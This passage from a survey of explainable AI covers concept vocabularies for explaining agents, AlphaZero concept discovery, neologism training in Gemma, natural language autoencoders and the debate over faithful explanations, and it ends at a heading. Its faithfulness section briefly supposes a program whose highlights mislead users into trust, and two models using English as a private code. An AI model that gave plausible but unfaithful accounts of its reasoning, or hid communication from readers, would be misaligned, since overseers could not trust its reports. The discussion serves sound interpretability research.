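Kambhampati and colleagues point out that a gap is especially hard to detect when the system uses the concepts to interpret a person's behaviour. If a user demonstrates the detour over the switch, a system without that concept might conclude that the user likes to walk along the left wall, and there is no failed foil to contradict this. They suggest the system should always remain somewhat uncertain about such conclusions.

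### False alarms

An empty list can also result from a classifier's mistake. If the classifier misses "skull not on left" once in a situation where walking left worked, a strict search discards the right answer. This happened to Sreedharan and colleagues in Montezuma's Revenge, where errors by some less accurate classifiers eliminated the true precondition and left the list empty. The search needs samples to eliminate irrelevant concepts, but the risk of such an error grows with each one. A classifier that misses a concept 1% of the time has a 63% chance of missing it at least once in 100 samples.

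The researchers therefore used the probabilistic version of the search, with a cutoff of 0.01. This prevents many false alarms but delays real ones. For example, an irrelevant concept might hold in 99% of situations. With a perfect classifier, the search eliminates it at the first absence, after 100 samples on average. If the classifier is right 99% of the time, half of the absences it reports are errors, and lowering the concept's probability from 0.5 to 0.01 takes about 1,200 samples. The researchers limited the search to 500 samples for Montezuma's Revenge. Their lists always contained the right concept, so these experiments don't test how reliably the method detects that it is missing.

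The list can also become empty when the user has supplied every necessary word. In Sreedharan and Kambhampati's example, the precondition for moving left is "not next to skull or has sword". The search eliminates "not next to skull" if the player walks through the skull with the sword, and "has sword" if the player walks left elsewhere without it. The textbook treats this as another missing concept, which can be supplied by a compound concept of the kind described earlier. Local sampling can also remove the problem, because the player can't get a sword on the first screen and "not next to skull" is enough there.

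Allowing every such combination can leave the system with a useless explanation. With negations, 18 concepts give 612 "or" conditions of two concepts and about 387 million of any length. One of these is always "anything except this exact row of concept values". If classifiers are perfect, the search can eliminate that condition only by finding a situation where the action works and every listed concept has the same value as in the failed one. Such a pair proves that the vocabulary can't express the difference. Without one, the condition always remains as an explanation. Designers therefore have to limit the length of these conditions, and an empty list then means only that the vocabulary provides no short explanation.

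### What a constrained system can notice

A system that must reason in the vocabulary has no fuller model in which to compare two boards that look the same to it. It may still observe that a push sometimes costs 1 and sometimes 10, even though every concept has the same value. But this would also happen in a game where dice determined the cost, so the variation alone doesn't prove that a concept is missing.

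*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen et al., 2024) proposes a test that can distinguish the two cases. The system estimates the future cost from each situation in two ways. The first adds the cost of the next step to the estimated cost from the situation that follows, which assumes that the description of a situation contains everything relevant about the past. The second averages the actual costs of complete games and doesn't need this assumption. The difference between the estimates, called the *lambda discrepancy*, is always zero if the assumption holds, even in a game of chance. Allen and colleagues prove that it is almost always non-zero in a broad class of tasks with hidden information.

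For example, suppose half of all games start two pushes from the target with the switch off, and the other half start one push away with it on. The system always pushes, and its only concept is the number of pushes left. With one push left, the average cost is 5.5. With two left, the stepwise estimate is 10 + 5.5 = 15.5, but complete games from there cost 20. The difference of 4.5 shows that the concept leaves out something that affects the cost.

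The discrepancy can be zero even when the switch matters. For example, if every game starts two pushes away and the switch is equally likely to be on or off, both estimates are 11. The discrepancy also doesn't identify what is missing. Allen and colleagues use it to train a memory, which can recover useful information from earlier steps but doesn't give a user a word for it.

### How much of a model do the concepts cover?

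Other measures compare a whole vocabulary with a whole model. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define a *completeness score* for networks that classify pictures or text. They divide a trained network $f$ into an early part, which turns the input $x$ into activations, and a later part $h$, which turns those activations into an answer. A new function $g$ then tries to reconstruct the activations from the concept scores $v(x)$ alone, and $h$ computes its answer from the reconstruction. If $y$ is the correct answer and $a_r$ the accuracy of random guessing, the score is

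$$\eta = \frac{\max_g P\big[h(g(v(x))) = y\big] - a_r}{P\big[f(x) = y\big] - a_r}$$

A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing. Yeh and colleagues applied this score to a network that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and was right 90% of the time. Four concepts scored 0.97, which corresponds to 88.8% accuracy if random guessing is right half the time.

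The score doesn't measure what share of the necessary words people have. Suppose the answer is "yes" when an odd number of concepts hold, and each holds independently half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess, so the score is 0. A researcher who adds concepts one at a time would see the score stay at 0 until the last concept raises it to 1.

A high score also doesn't guarantee that people understand the concepts. An algorithm found the four film concepts in the network's activations, and people have to guess their meaning from typical phrases. One is plainly about bad films, with words such as "worst" and "awful", but another seems to be about plots and gives no clear verdict. Yeh and colleagues note that if the concepts score highly but make little sense to people, the network may be using something that is hard to explain.

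The score also compares overall accuracy, not individual answers. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a simple form of the score's main term that measures agreement with the network's own answers. For one yes-or-no concept $c$ and a yes-or-no network $h$, with both coded as $+1$ or $-1$, it is

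$$S = \frac12 + \frac12 \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\big| \, P(c(x) = \ell)$$

$S$ is how often one can guess the network's answer from the concept. Suppose the concept holds in 60% of cases. If the network answers "yes" in 90% of those cases and "no" in 70% of the rest, then $S = 0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.82$. In general, computing the completeness score requires training $g$ first, which can take a long time.

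### Separating the explained part from the rest

*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) divides a network's behaviour into a part that human-labelled attributes explain and a remainder. It first trains a weighted sum of the attributes to reproduce the network's answers, right or wrong. It then keeps these weights fixed and adds a few unnamed features from the network's activations to account for as many of the remaining answers as possible.

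Six attributes, including sky, floor and tree, reproduced 95.7% of the answers of a network that classified scenes as indoor or outdoor. A weighted sum of all the network's features reproduced 97.7% on the same pictures, which gives a practical ceiling. For a network that sorted scenes into 16 kinds, the attributes reproduced only 46.2% of the answers, against a ceiling of 78.0%. Adding eight unnamed features to the attributes raised the share reproduced to over 75%.

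The remainder can overstate how much is missing from the vocabulary. The attributes reproduced 99% of the network's "home or hotel" answers but none of its answers for seven other kinds of scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the pictures included too few examples of some kinds. The remainder may also include answers that depend on the listed attributes in ways a weighted sum can't express.

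Still, people can use the remainder to find new words. The researchers looked at the pictures that activated each unnamed feature most and least strongly. Some of these groups had an obvious theme, such as castle-like buildings or people eating. People could name these themes and add the names to the list.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also applied ELUDE to the joint concept bottleneck model that Koh and colleagues had trained on bird photographs. The 112 attributes reproduced 29.4% of its answers, barely more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network. Adding eight unnamed features raised the figure for the bottleneck model to over 80%, while the ordinary network needed 32 to get close to its ceiling. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the concept scores carried additional information, which is the leakage described earlier. The noisy attribute labels may also explain part of the gap.

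An explanation depends on the example pictures as well as the words. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same scene network using two collections of labelled pictures. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstands, goals, ice rinks and scoreboards with one collection, and toys and roads with the other. It is therefore worth checking whether the pictures suit the network before asking a user for more concepts.

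### Asking for the missing word

If the user knows the missing concept, the system can ask for more concepts, but the user may respond with many irrelevant ones. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* suggests showing the user a situation where the action failed and one where it worked, and asking for a concept that is absent from the first and present in the second. The system then shows more situations where the action worked. If the concept is absent from one of them, the user has to suggest another concept.

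The task is easier if the two situations are similar. In the switch game, the best pair would be two boards that differ only in the colour of the switch cell. If the boards also differed in the positions of the player and the box, the user might name one of those differences first.

The system can add a saliency map as a hint about where to look. According to the textbook, this would restrict the examples to situations where the system would have chosen the action that failed in the foil. Sreedharan and colleagues would still test any concept the user suggests, because a highlighted area may have nothing to do with the failure. These are proposals, and in 2021 Sreedharan and Kambhampati called this kind of directed questioning an open problem.

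A new concept also needs a classifier, and some concepts are hard to learn. In *Overlooked Factors*, simple classifiers for "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" performed worse than the scene network did for "bathroom".

Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022), in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents*, built PRESCA, a system that learns a missing concept while a person is using it. Here the user notices the gap, because they want to state a preference and lack a shared word for it. In a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, an agent has to bring a ladder to a target. The agent can make a ladder from a plank or repair a broken one from a storage area. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area, but the system has no concept for "in storage area".

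PRESCA asks the user how the new concept relates to a known one. The user explains that the agent must be in the storage area before it can have the broken ladder. So whenever "has broken ladder" changes from false to true, the system can infer that the agent was in the storage area just before. Asking the user about random situations would be inefficient, because if the agent is in the storage area in 1% of them, the user would have to judge about 100 for each positive example.

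These moments provide the first likely examples. PRESCA looks for more in situations a few steps away, since a concept usually stays true for a while. It assumes most other situations are negative examples. The user confirms or corrects the labels, and the system trains a classifier and then an agent that avoids the storage area. It also adds the concept to the vocabulary, so later users can refer to it without further training.

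Soni and colleagues report that the system effectively matched the agent's behaviour to the user's preference in this environment. The user has to understand the task well enough to give the causal relation, unless a symbolic model already supplies it. Some relations are also less informative than others. For example, the agent can make a ladder from either a plank or a broken ladder, so the system can't tell from "has ladder" becoming true which one the agent had.

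### How many concepts can people use?

A longer vocabulary leaves fewer gaps, but people may struggle to use it. In *Overlooked Factors*, one explanation of why a network classified a picture as a bedroom listed 37 concepts with weights from +4.2 for a bed to −0.1 for a flower. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to find out how many concepts they could handle. Participants marked which of the listed concepts appeared in a picture, saw how these affected the scores of four possible answers, and guessed which answer the network had given. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each answer instead.

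| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median seconds per picture | Correct guesses of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | not asked | 11.6 | 60.0% |

People who saw 32 concepts took more than twice as long as those who saw eight, recognised a smaller share of the concepts and were no better at predicting the network's output. Given how widely individual results varied, the concept-based explanations had little or no advantage over example pictures. When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and could see that longer ones matched the network more often, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend fewer than 32 concepts per explanation. Most participants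 knew little about machine learning, and the researchers note that developers might accept longer explanations if they were more accurate.

This limits the length of an explanation, not the size of the vocabulary. The foil method can search hundreds of concepts and show the user a single missing precondition. In Bogani and colleagues' later experiments, people saw only six concepts at a time. A large vocabulary does make the search harder, because each added concept needs a classifier and is another candidate that may survive by chance.

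## What if people have no word for what the system uses?

Asking the user for a missing concept can't help if nobody has it, as with the idea behind AlphaGo's 37th move. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the system may have to teach people its concepts, using techniques from tutoring software. The first step is to find out which of the system's concepts people already share.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

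AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so any human concepts in its network must have arisen independently. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such concepts with the help of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion. They needed concepts that a computer can calculate for any position. Some, such as king safety, came from the hand-written evaluation in the chess engine Stockfish 8, and the researchers programmed 116 more, such as whether a player still has both bishops.

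They then took up to 100,000 positions from human games and trained a probe for each concept, a simple formula that estimates the concept's value from the activations $z_d$ in layer $d$:

$$g(z_d) = w^\top z_d + b$$

They repeated this for every layer, and for copies of the network saved at different points in training. Probes generally did badly on the raw board and on an untrained network, so where a probe did well, training had made the concept easier to read off.

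Many concepts were hard to detect in AlphaZero until about 32,000 of its million training steps, and then appeared quickly. McGrath and colleagues approximated AlphaZero's estimate of who would win using only the difference between the two players' counts of each piece. After about 128,000 steps, the weights for the pieces came close to the values beginners learn, such as about nine pawns for a queen. King safety and mobility became important later than piece values.

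Human concepts covered only part of what AlphaZero's network had learned. Probe accuracy usually stopped improving about halfway through its 20 main layers, so the later layers were either choosing a move or computing something outside the list of human concepts. When the researchers broke down the activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, they couldn't explain most of the patterns in the later layers. As AlphaZero got stronger, its match with Stockfish's measure of threats improved at first and then declined. A good probe result shows that the information is present in the network, but not whether the network uses it.

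### Extracting a concept without a name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's choices instead of a list of human concepts. Before each move, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with clearly worse ones, and assumed that some concept accounted for the preference. They represented the concept as a direction $v$ in the activations of one layer, which they found by solving

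$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

$z_t^{+}$ is the activations after $t$ moves of the preferred continuation, and $z_t^{-}$ is those after $t$ moves of a worse one. At every step, the concept must be at least as strong along the preferred line as along the worse one. Setting every entry of $v$ to zero would also satisfy this, so a practical version has to rule it out. For a plan that avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. Minimising the sum of absolute values, $\lVert v \rVert_1$, keeps most entries of $v$ at zero, so the concept depends on relatively few activations.

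To find advanced ideas, the researchers used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They focused on two layers where positions from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than positions from human games. In one of these layers, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent ways and positions from human games in 7,857.

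Many of the resulting directions were useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another program. They collected positions that illustrated the concept and chose as the pupil an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the pupil on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. It improved much more than a pupil trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could match the effect of 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

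The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each $v$ from $k$ basic patterns $u_i^h$ found in human games, and again from $k$ patterns $u_i^a$ found in AlphaZero's games. The novelty score is the difference between the errors:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

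The second filter kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reconstructed it better than patterns from human games did, for every number of patterns $k$ tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. At these rates, about 175 of 10,000 candidates would pass both. But a concept can pass the second filter just because it is uncommon in the sample of human games, so passing doesn't establish that no player has ever thought of it.

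An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), also tested whether directions of this kind affect play. Pushing AlphaZero's activations along the direction for a known human concept helped it solve more puzzles that required that concept. This supports the method, though the test didn't cover the new concepts.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all of whom had won world championship titles. Each player worked on three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. The researchers never named or described a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

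| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop further to provoke a pawn move, and planned to retreat it afterward to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move slightly weakens the opponent's king, which in one continuation lets White give up the queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster called the idea "clever", and their score on that concept rose from zero to two out of four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses while improving one's own pieces, but warn that this may not fully capture it. The grandmaster may have learned to use an idea that still has no adequate description.

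Other lessons failed. The 2023 version describes one on a concept that gives space priority over material. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson, but afterwards rejected the right move in a new puzzle because the opponent could try to hold on to extra material. Players also sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another, which the researchers attributed to overthinking.

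Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because 13 whole-number changes with this average and this pattern of rises and falls would have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would probably still be significant, but by a much smaller margin.

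The researchers call the study a proof of concept. They acknowledge that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that the lessons may simply have prompted players to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero moves, which could have tested that second possibility.

### Adding a word to a language model

The grandmasters learned from examples alone, but people need a name for a concept to discuss it or ask a system for it. Hewitt and colleagues therefore argue that people and machines should develop new words together. A good word is general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to be informative. People can also combine it with other words, as in "houseboat".

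New words also discourage people from assuming that a machine's concept matches their own. When researchers at OpenAI found a network unit that tracked whether a review was positive, they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new label, to remind people that the machine's version may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet discovered.

Their method uses the fact that a language model converts each word into an embedding, or row of numbers. They add a new word $w$ and adjust only its embedding $E_w$, leaving the rest of the model fixed:

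$$\min_{E_w} \ \mathbb{E}\big[L(x, y_c, y_r)\big]$$

Each example contains a request $x$ that includes the new word, a response $y_c$ that fits the intended meaning, and a response $y_r$ that doesn't. The loss $L$ falls as the model favours the fitting response more. The model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

If people choose the responses, the word can teach the model a human concept. Hewitt and colleagues trained one word to make Google's Gemma model respect length limits, such as 600 to 1,000 words. In their test, Gemma's responses never met the limits without the word, but many did with it. Another word made responses more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always answered 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The word raised this chance substantially.

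If the model chooses the responses used to train the word, the word can express one of the model's own concepts. In a third experiment, Gemma scored its own responses out of 5, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Responses averaged 3.8 when the request was for an "extremely" good response, in this new sense, and 3.2 when it was for an "extremely not" good one, a modest difference. The word had no definition, so people had to read the responses to learn that Gemma seemed to favour effusive language and often gave refusals low scores.

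In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. On average, using the word closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's ordinary responses and the training examples, though the word for long answers closed only 36%. The researchers then asked Gemma about each word, had another model summarise its replies, and replaced the word in the request with the summary. The summaries closed 83% of the gap, so Gemma could often describe its new words well enough for the description to stand in for the word.

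Single-word synonyms worked less well, and some made no sense to people. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median length of responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Such words, which the researchers call "machine-only synonyms", show that an ordinary English word can mean something different to a machine.

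Most of the seven concepts were human ones that the researchers taught to the model. A later experiment came closer to a machine concept, with a word for responses that have a higher probability under a Gemini model than a reference response does. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, and 28% when the request included examples instead. Users could therefore ask for a property they couldn't define, but they couldn't learn from the word what makes a response more probable under Gemini.

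### Will machine concepts converge with ours?

New words would be less necessary if machines came to share human concepts as they improved. One argument for expecting this is that language models have become much more human-like as they have grown. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap between human and machine concepts may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but they expect superhuman systems to widen it again, because those systems will do things people don't know how to do.

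The best-known version of the idea is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarizes its claim that increasingly capable models move toward a shared statistical representation of the world, even if they differ in design or learn from different kinds of data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

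One common test compares each item's neighbours in two models. Suppose both models encode the same 1,000 pictures. For each picture, a researcher lists the ten others that each model represents most similarly to it, then counts how many are on both lists. Unrelated models would share an average of about 0.1 pictures per pair of lists by chance. Other tests compare the arrangement of all the pictures.

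*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. For example, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and keep the best match. Two networks with 20 layers each give 400 pairs, while two with 60 layers give 3,600, so the larger pair has more chances of a lucky match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the items to see what scores chance would produce. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall arrangement disappeared. Different models still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

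The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the convergence in overall arrangement can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match over layers, so they consider the question open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that similar scores may partly reflect spurious correlations and don't establish that two models represent the same thing.

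Even if all machines used the same concepts, people would still have no words for some of them. Two chess programs could share a concept that no human has, just as Gemma and Gemini both treat "lack" as a request for brevity. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) therefore treats similarity to human brain activity as a separate test of the hypothesis.

The chess evidence for convergence is mixed. AlphaZero rediscovered human piece values without human data. But in one well-known opening, where many experts now consider two replies equally good, two training runs of AlphaZero put 86% and 89% of their preference on one reply, and two others put 89% and 93% on the other. McGrath and colleagues conclude that there is more than one path to mastering chess. However, the networks could prefer different moves and still have similar concepts.

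Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. Probes detected concepts such as centre control with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy typically fell to between 50% and 65% by the 15th of its 18 layers. They conclude that the representations the network uses to win games diverge from human thinking. But the network may use human concepts early on and then keep only the information it needs to choose a move. Comparing the layers of one network also can't show whether networks become less human-like as they get stronger.

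### Would longer descriptions be enough?

Hewitt and colleagues objected that replacing a missing word with a longer description would be cumbersome, but they did not claim it would be impossible. Researchers have since begun to measure how much of a network's internal state ordinary English can convey.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One receives an activation $h$ from the model under study and writes a description of it. The other sees only this text and produces a reconstruction, $\hat h$. If $\bar h$ is the average activation, the score is

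$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means the text is no more useful than always guessing the average, and 1 means the reconstruction is perfect. For several of Anthropic's Claude models, scores reached 0.6 to 0.8. A few short paragraphs of English can therefore convey most of the variation in the activations, which is good evidence that existing words can describe much of what the models use. The remaining 20% to 40% may also be expressible, since scores were still rising slowly with more training.

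But a high score doesn't guarantee that people understand the text the way the second model does. In principle, the two models could use English words as a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by starting both models on ordinary summaries and penalising departures from normal language. In one test, Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the edit into a change in Claude's activations, and got the new rhyme about half the time. So at least some of the words meant roughly what they appeared to mean.

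Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested what a reader can learn from the descriptions. They gave a small language model, Qwen3-8B, either an essay or descriptions of its own activations while reading the essay, and asked for the writer's native language. It usually answered more accurately from the descriptions, so the descriptions put into words something the model had picked up but couldn't reliably report. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about other things, such as when a book was written. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training drops details that contribute little to the reconstruction, even if a person would find them useful.

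The descriptions can also contain false details, such as the name of a king who doesn't appear in the text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) limits the growth of such errors by having the second model predict a range of activations that fit the description instead of a single one. A description may also identify an activation without explaining it, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) suggests. For example, a description of AlphaGo's activations before its 37th move might let another program reconstruct them without enabling a Go player to find such a move in a new position. The grandmasters' test was stricter in this respect, because they had to apply what they had learned.

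### Would a complete map be enough?

Some researchers would prefer to avoid both new words and loose descriptions by mapping every feature and mechanism in a network. Hewitt and colleagues object that this gets harder as networks grow, and that even a complete map might not provide understanding. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, but this hasn't been enough to explain how the system works. It is also unclear what a complete map should include, since a network can be described by its layers, its individual units or even the atoms in the chips it runs on.

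A partial map can still help people find concepts worth naming. Schut and colleagues needed access to AlphaZero's activations to find such concepts, and they linked some of them to familiar ideas such as control of space. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on networks' internal mechanisms, notes that most of this work looks for concepts people can readily understand, and that concepts without a natural human description remain underexplored. Researchers have already mapped the unexplained patterns in AlphaZero's later layers in this way, but people still don't know what most of them mean.

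## Is such an explanation true of the system?

An explanation can misdescribe how the system decided even when the vocabulary contains every word the explanation needs. This is the main drawback of using a vocabulary only for explanation, since the system doesn't decide in the user's words.

### Convincing or faithful

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what actually determined the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a program that answers questions about a text and highlights the words that supposedly mattered. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and do better as a result, although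 the highlights have nothing to do with how the program reached its answers.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers not to measure faithfulness by asking people to rate explanations, or by testing how well people perform with them. People can't judge whether an explanation matches a model's reasoning, because if they already understood the reasoning, they wouldn't need the explanation.

This limits what the user studies of the foil method can show. Students found its explanations useful and finished the game faster with them, which suggests that the stated rule was true of the game. But neither result is evidence about why an agent crossed the switch.

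### Why a plan is better, and how the system chose it

Pat Langley's *Varieties of Explainable Agency* (ICAPS planning conference workshop, 2019) distinguished two kinds of explanation. As Sreedharan and Kambhampati describe them, a *preference account* shows why a decision is better than the user's alternative, while a *process account* shows how the system reached that decision. In the switch game, "the detour costs 9 and pushing straight away costs 30" is a preference account. Anyone with a model of the game can check it without knowing how the agent chose. A process account would have to add that the agent compared these costs, or did something equivalent.

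Suppose one agent is a planner that calculates the cost of each route and takes the one with the lowest. Another agent has trained only on boards where the switch starts off, and has formed a habit of crossing the coloured cell before it pushes. On those boards, both agents make the same moves, and the preference account is true of both. If the switch starts on, the planner pushes three times at a total cost of 3. The second agent still crosses the cell, which turns the switch off. Its detour costs 6 and its pushes cost 30. A user who had taken the preference account as a description of the second agent's reasoning would have expected it to push at once.

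Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the agent reasons correctly from its internal model. If so, its behaviour will fit any explanation that is true of that model, but otherwise the explanation may lead people to trust the agent more than they should. Sreedharan and Kambhampati add that this was often hard to guarantee with the reinforcement-learning methods of the time. The method therefore supports preference accounts directly, but supports process accounts only if the assumption holds. Preference accounts are still valuable when a person and a system plan together, because what matters then is which option is better.

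Even the planner doesn't need to have a concept like "switch on". It may simulate each route from the pixels and add up the costs. The explanation then translates a regularity in the planner's model into human terms, and it is faithful to the extent that this regularity determined how the routes compared.

*Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency* (Langley, 2019) sets a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to give genuine insight into why the agent acted, which rules out plausible rationalisations after the fact. Langley concludes that agents should make decisions in transparent ways, and that opaque policies learned from large training sets will not suffice. Such an agent would store the alternatives it considers while planning and its reasons for choosing one, then retrieve this record when a user asks.

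The record would be a process account, but people could read it only if the agent's reasons were already in terms they understood. AlphaGo's search also keeps track of the moves it considers, but its reasons for rating one position above another are in the activations of its networks. Meeting Langley's standard therefore requires a system constrained to reason in human terms, and an incomplete vocabulary limits how well such a system can perform.

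### Must an explanation be wrong somewhere?

Rudin objects more generally to explaining opaque models. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would equal the model, and people could use the explanation alone. So if people still need the opaque model, any explanation of it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and users don't know which ones. Rudin concludes that they can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

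This is a strong argument against explanations meant to replace a whole model, such as a short list of rules that predicts all its answers. But an explanation can leave things out without being false. "Moving left requires the skull not to be on the left" is true in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, but it couldn't replace the agent because it leaves out where the player should go. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) makes a similar reply to Rudin, arguing that local explanations, which cover only part of a model's behaviour, can complement an understanding of the whole and reveal details that a global explanation might miss.

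Jacovi and Goldberg largely accept Rudin's premise. They expect an explanation to go wrong for some inputs because it simplifies the model's reasoning. But since they consider a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions. Such measurements would partly answer Rudin's worry about the unknown 10% if they showed where a method tends to fail. Even so, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that pessimism about such explanations now prevails in medicine and beyond.

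Local explanations also have a drawback, since they may reveal very little about other cases. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of −0.2, and approval requires a score above 0. A *gradient explanation* gives the slope of the score at the applicant's current position, which here is a rise of 0.1 for every \$1,000 less debt. The slope describes only that exact position, so the applicant can't conclude that paying off \$3,000 would be enough, because the score could start to fall after the first dollar.

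The conclusion would be safe if the applicant also knew that the slope changes by at most 0.01 for every \$1,000. After paying off $t$ thousand dollars, the score would then be at least

$$-0.2 + 0.1t - 0.005t^2$$

which is 0.055 when $t = 3$.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025), Günther, Szabados and colleagues prove that this problem is quite general for tabular data. They start with the set of functions that the user thinks the model might be. Learning the model's answer for one case $x_0$ narrows this set to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}^{x_0}$, and learning the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}^{x_0}$. They call the explanation *informative* if it rules out some possible behaviour, meaning that for some random samples of cases, the functions in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}^{x_0}$ can produce fewer patterns of answers than those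 in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}^{x_0}$.

Gradient explanations are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. SHAP, which divides the credit for an answer among the features, and anchors, which give a simple rule that usually leads to the same answer, are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any size. This holds for any finite number of explanations. But these methods become informative when the user knows that the model is simple enough, for example that its slopes and curvature are small or that it is a shallow tree.

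So local explanations can avoid Rudin's charge that they are wrong, but users can generalise from them only if they know something else about the model. The proofs don't cover the symbolic method of Sreedharan and colleagues, but it relies on similar background knowledge. It can infer a rule about walking left from a few hundred samples because it assumes that each action has a fixed set of preconditions, all of which must hold.

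### Accurate predictions from the wrong features

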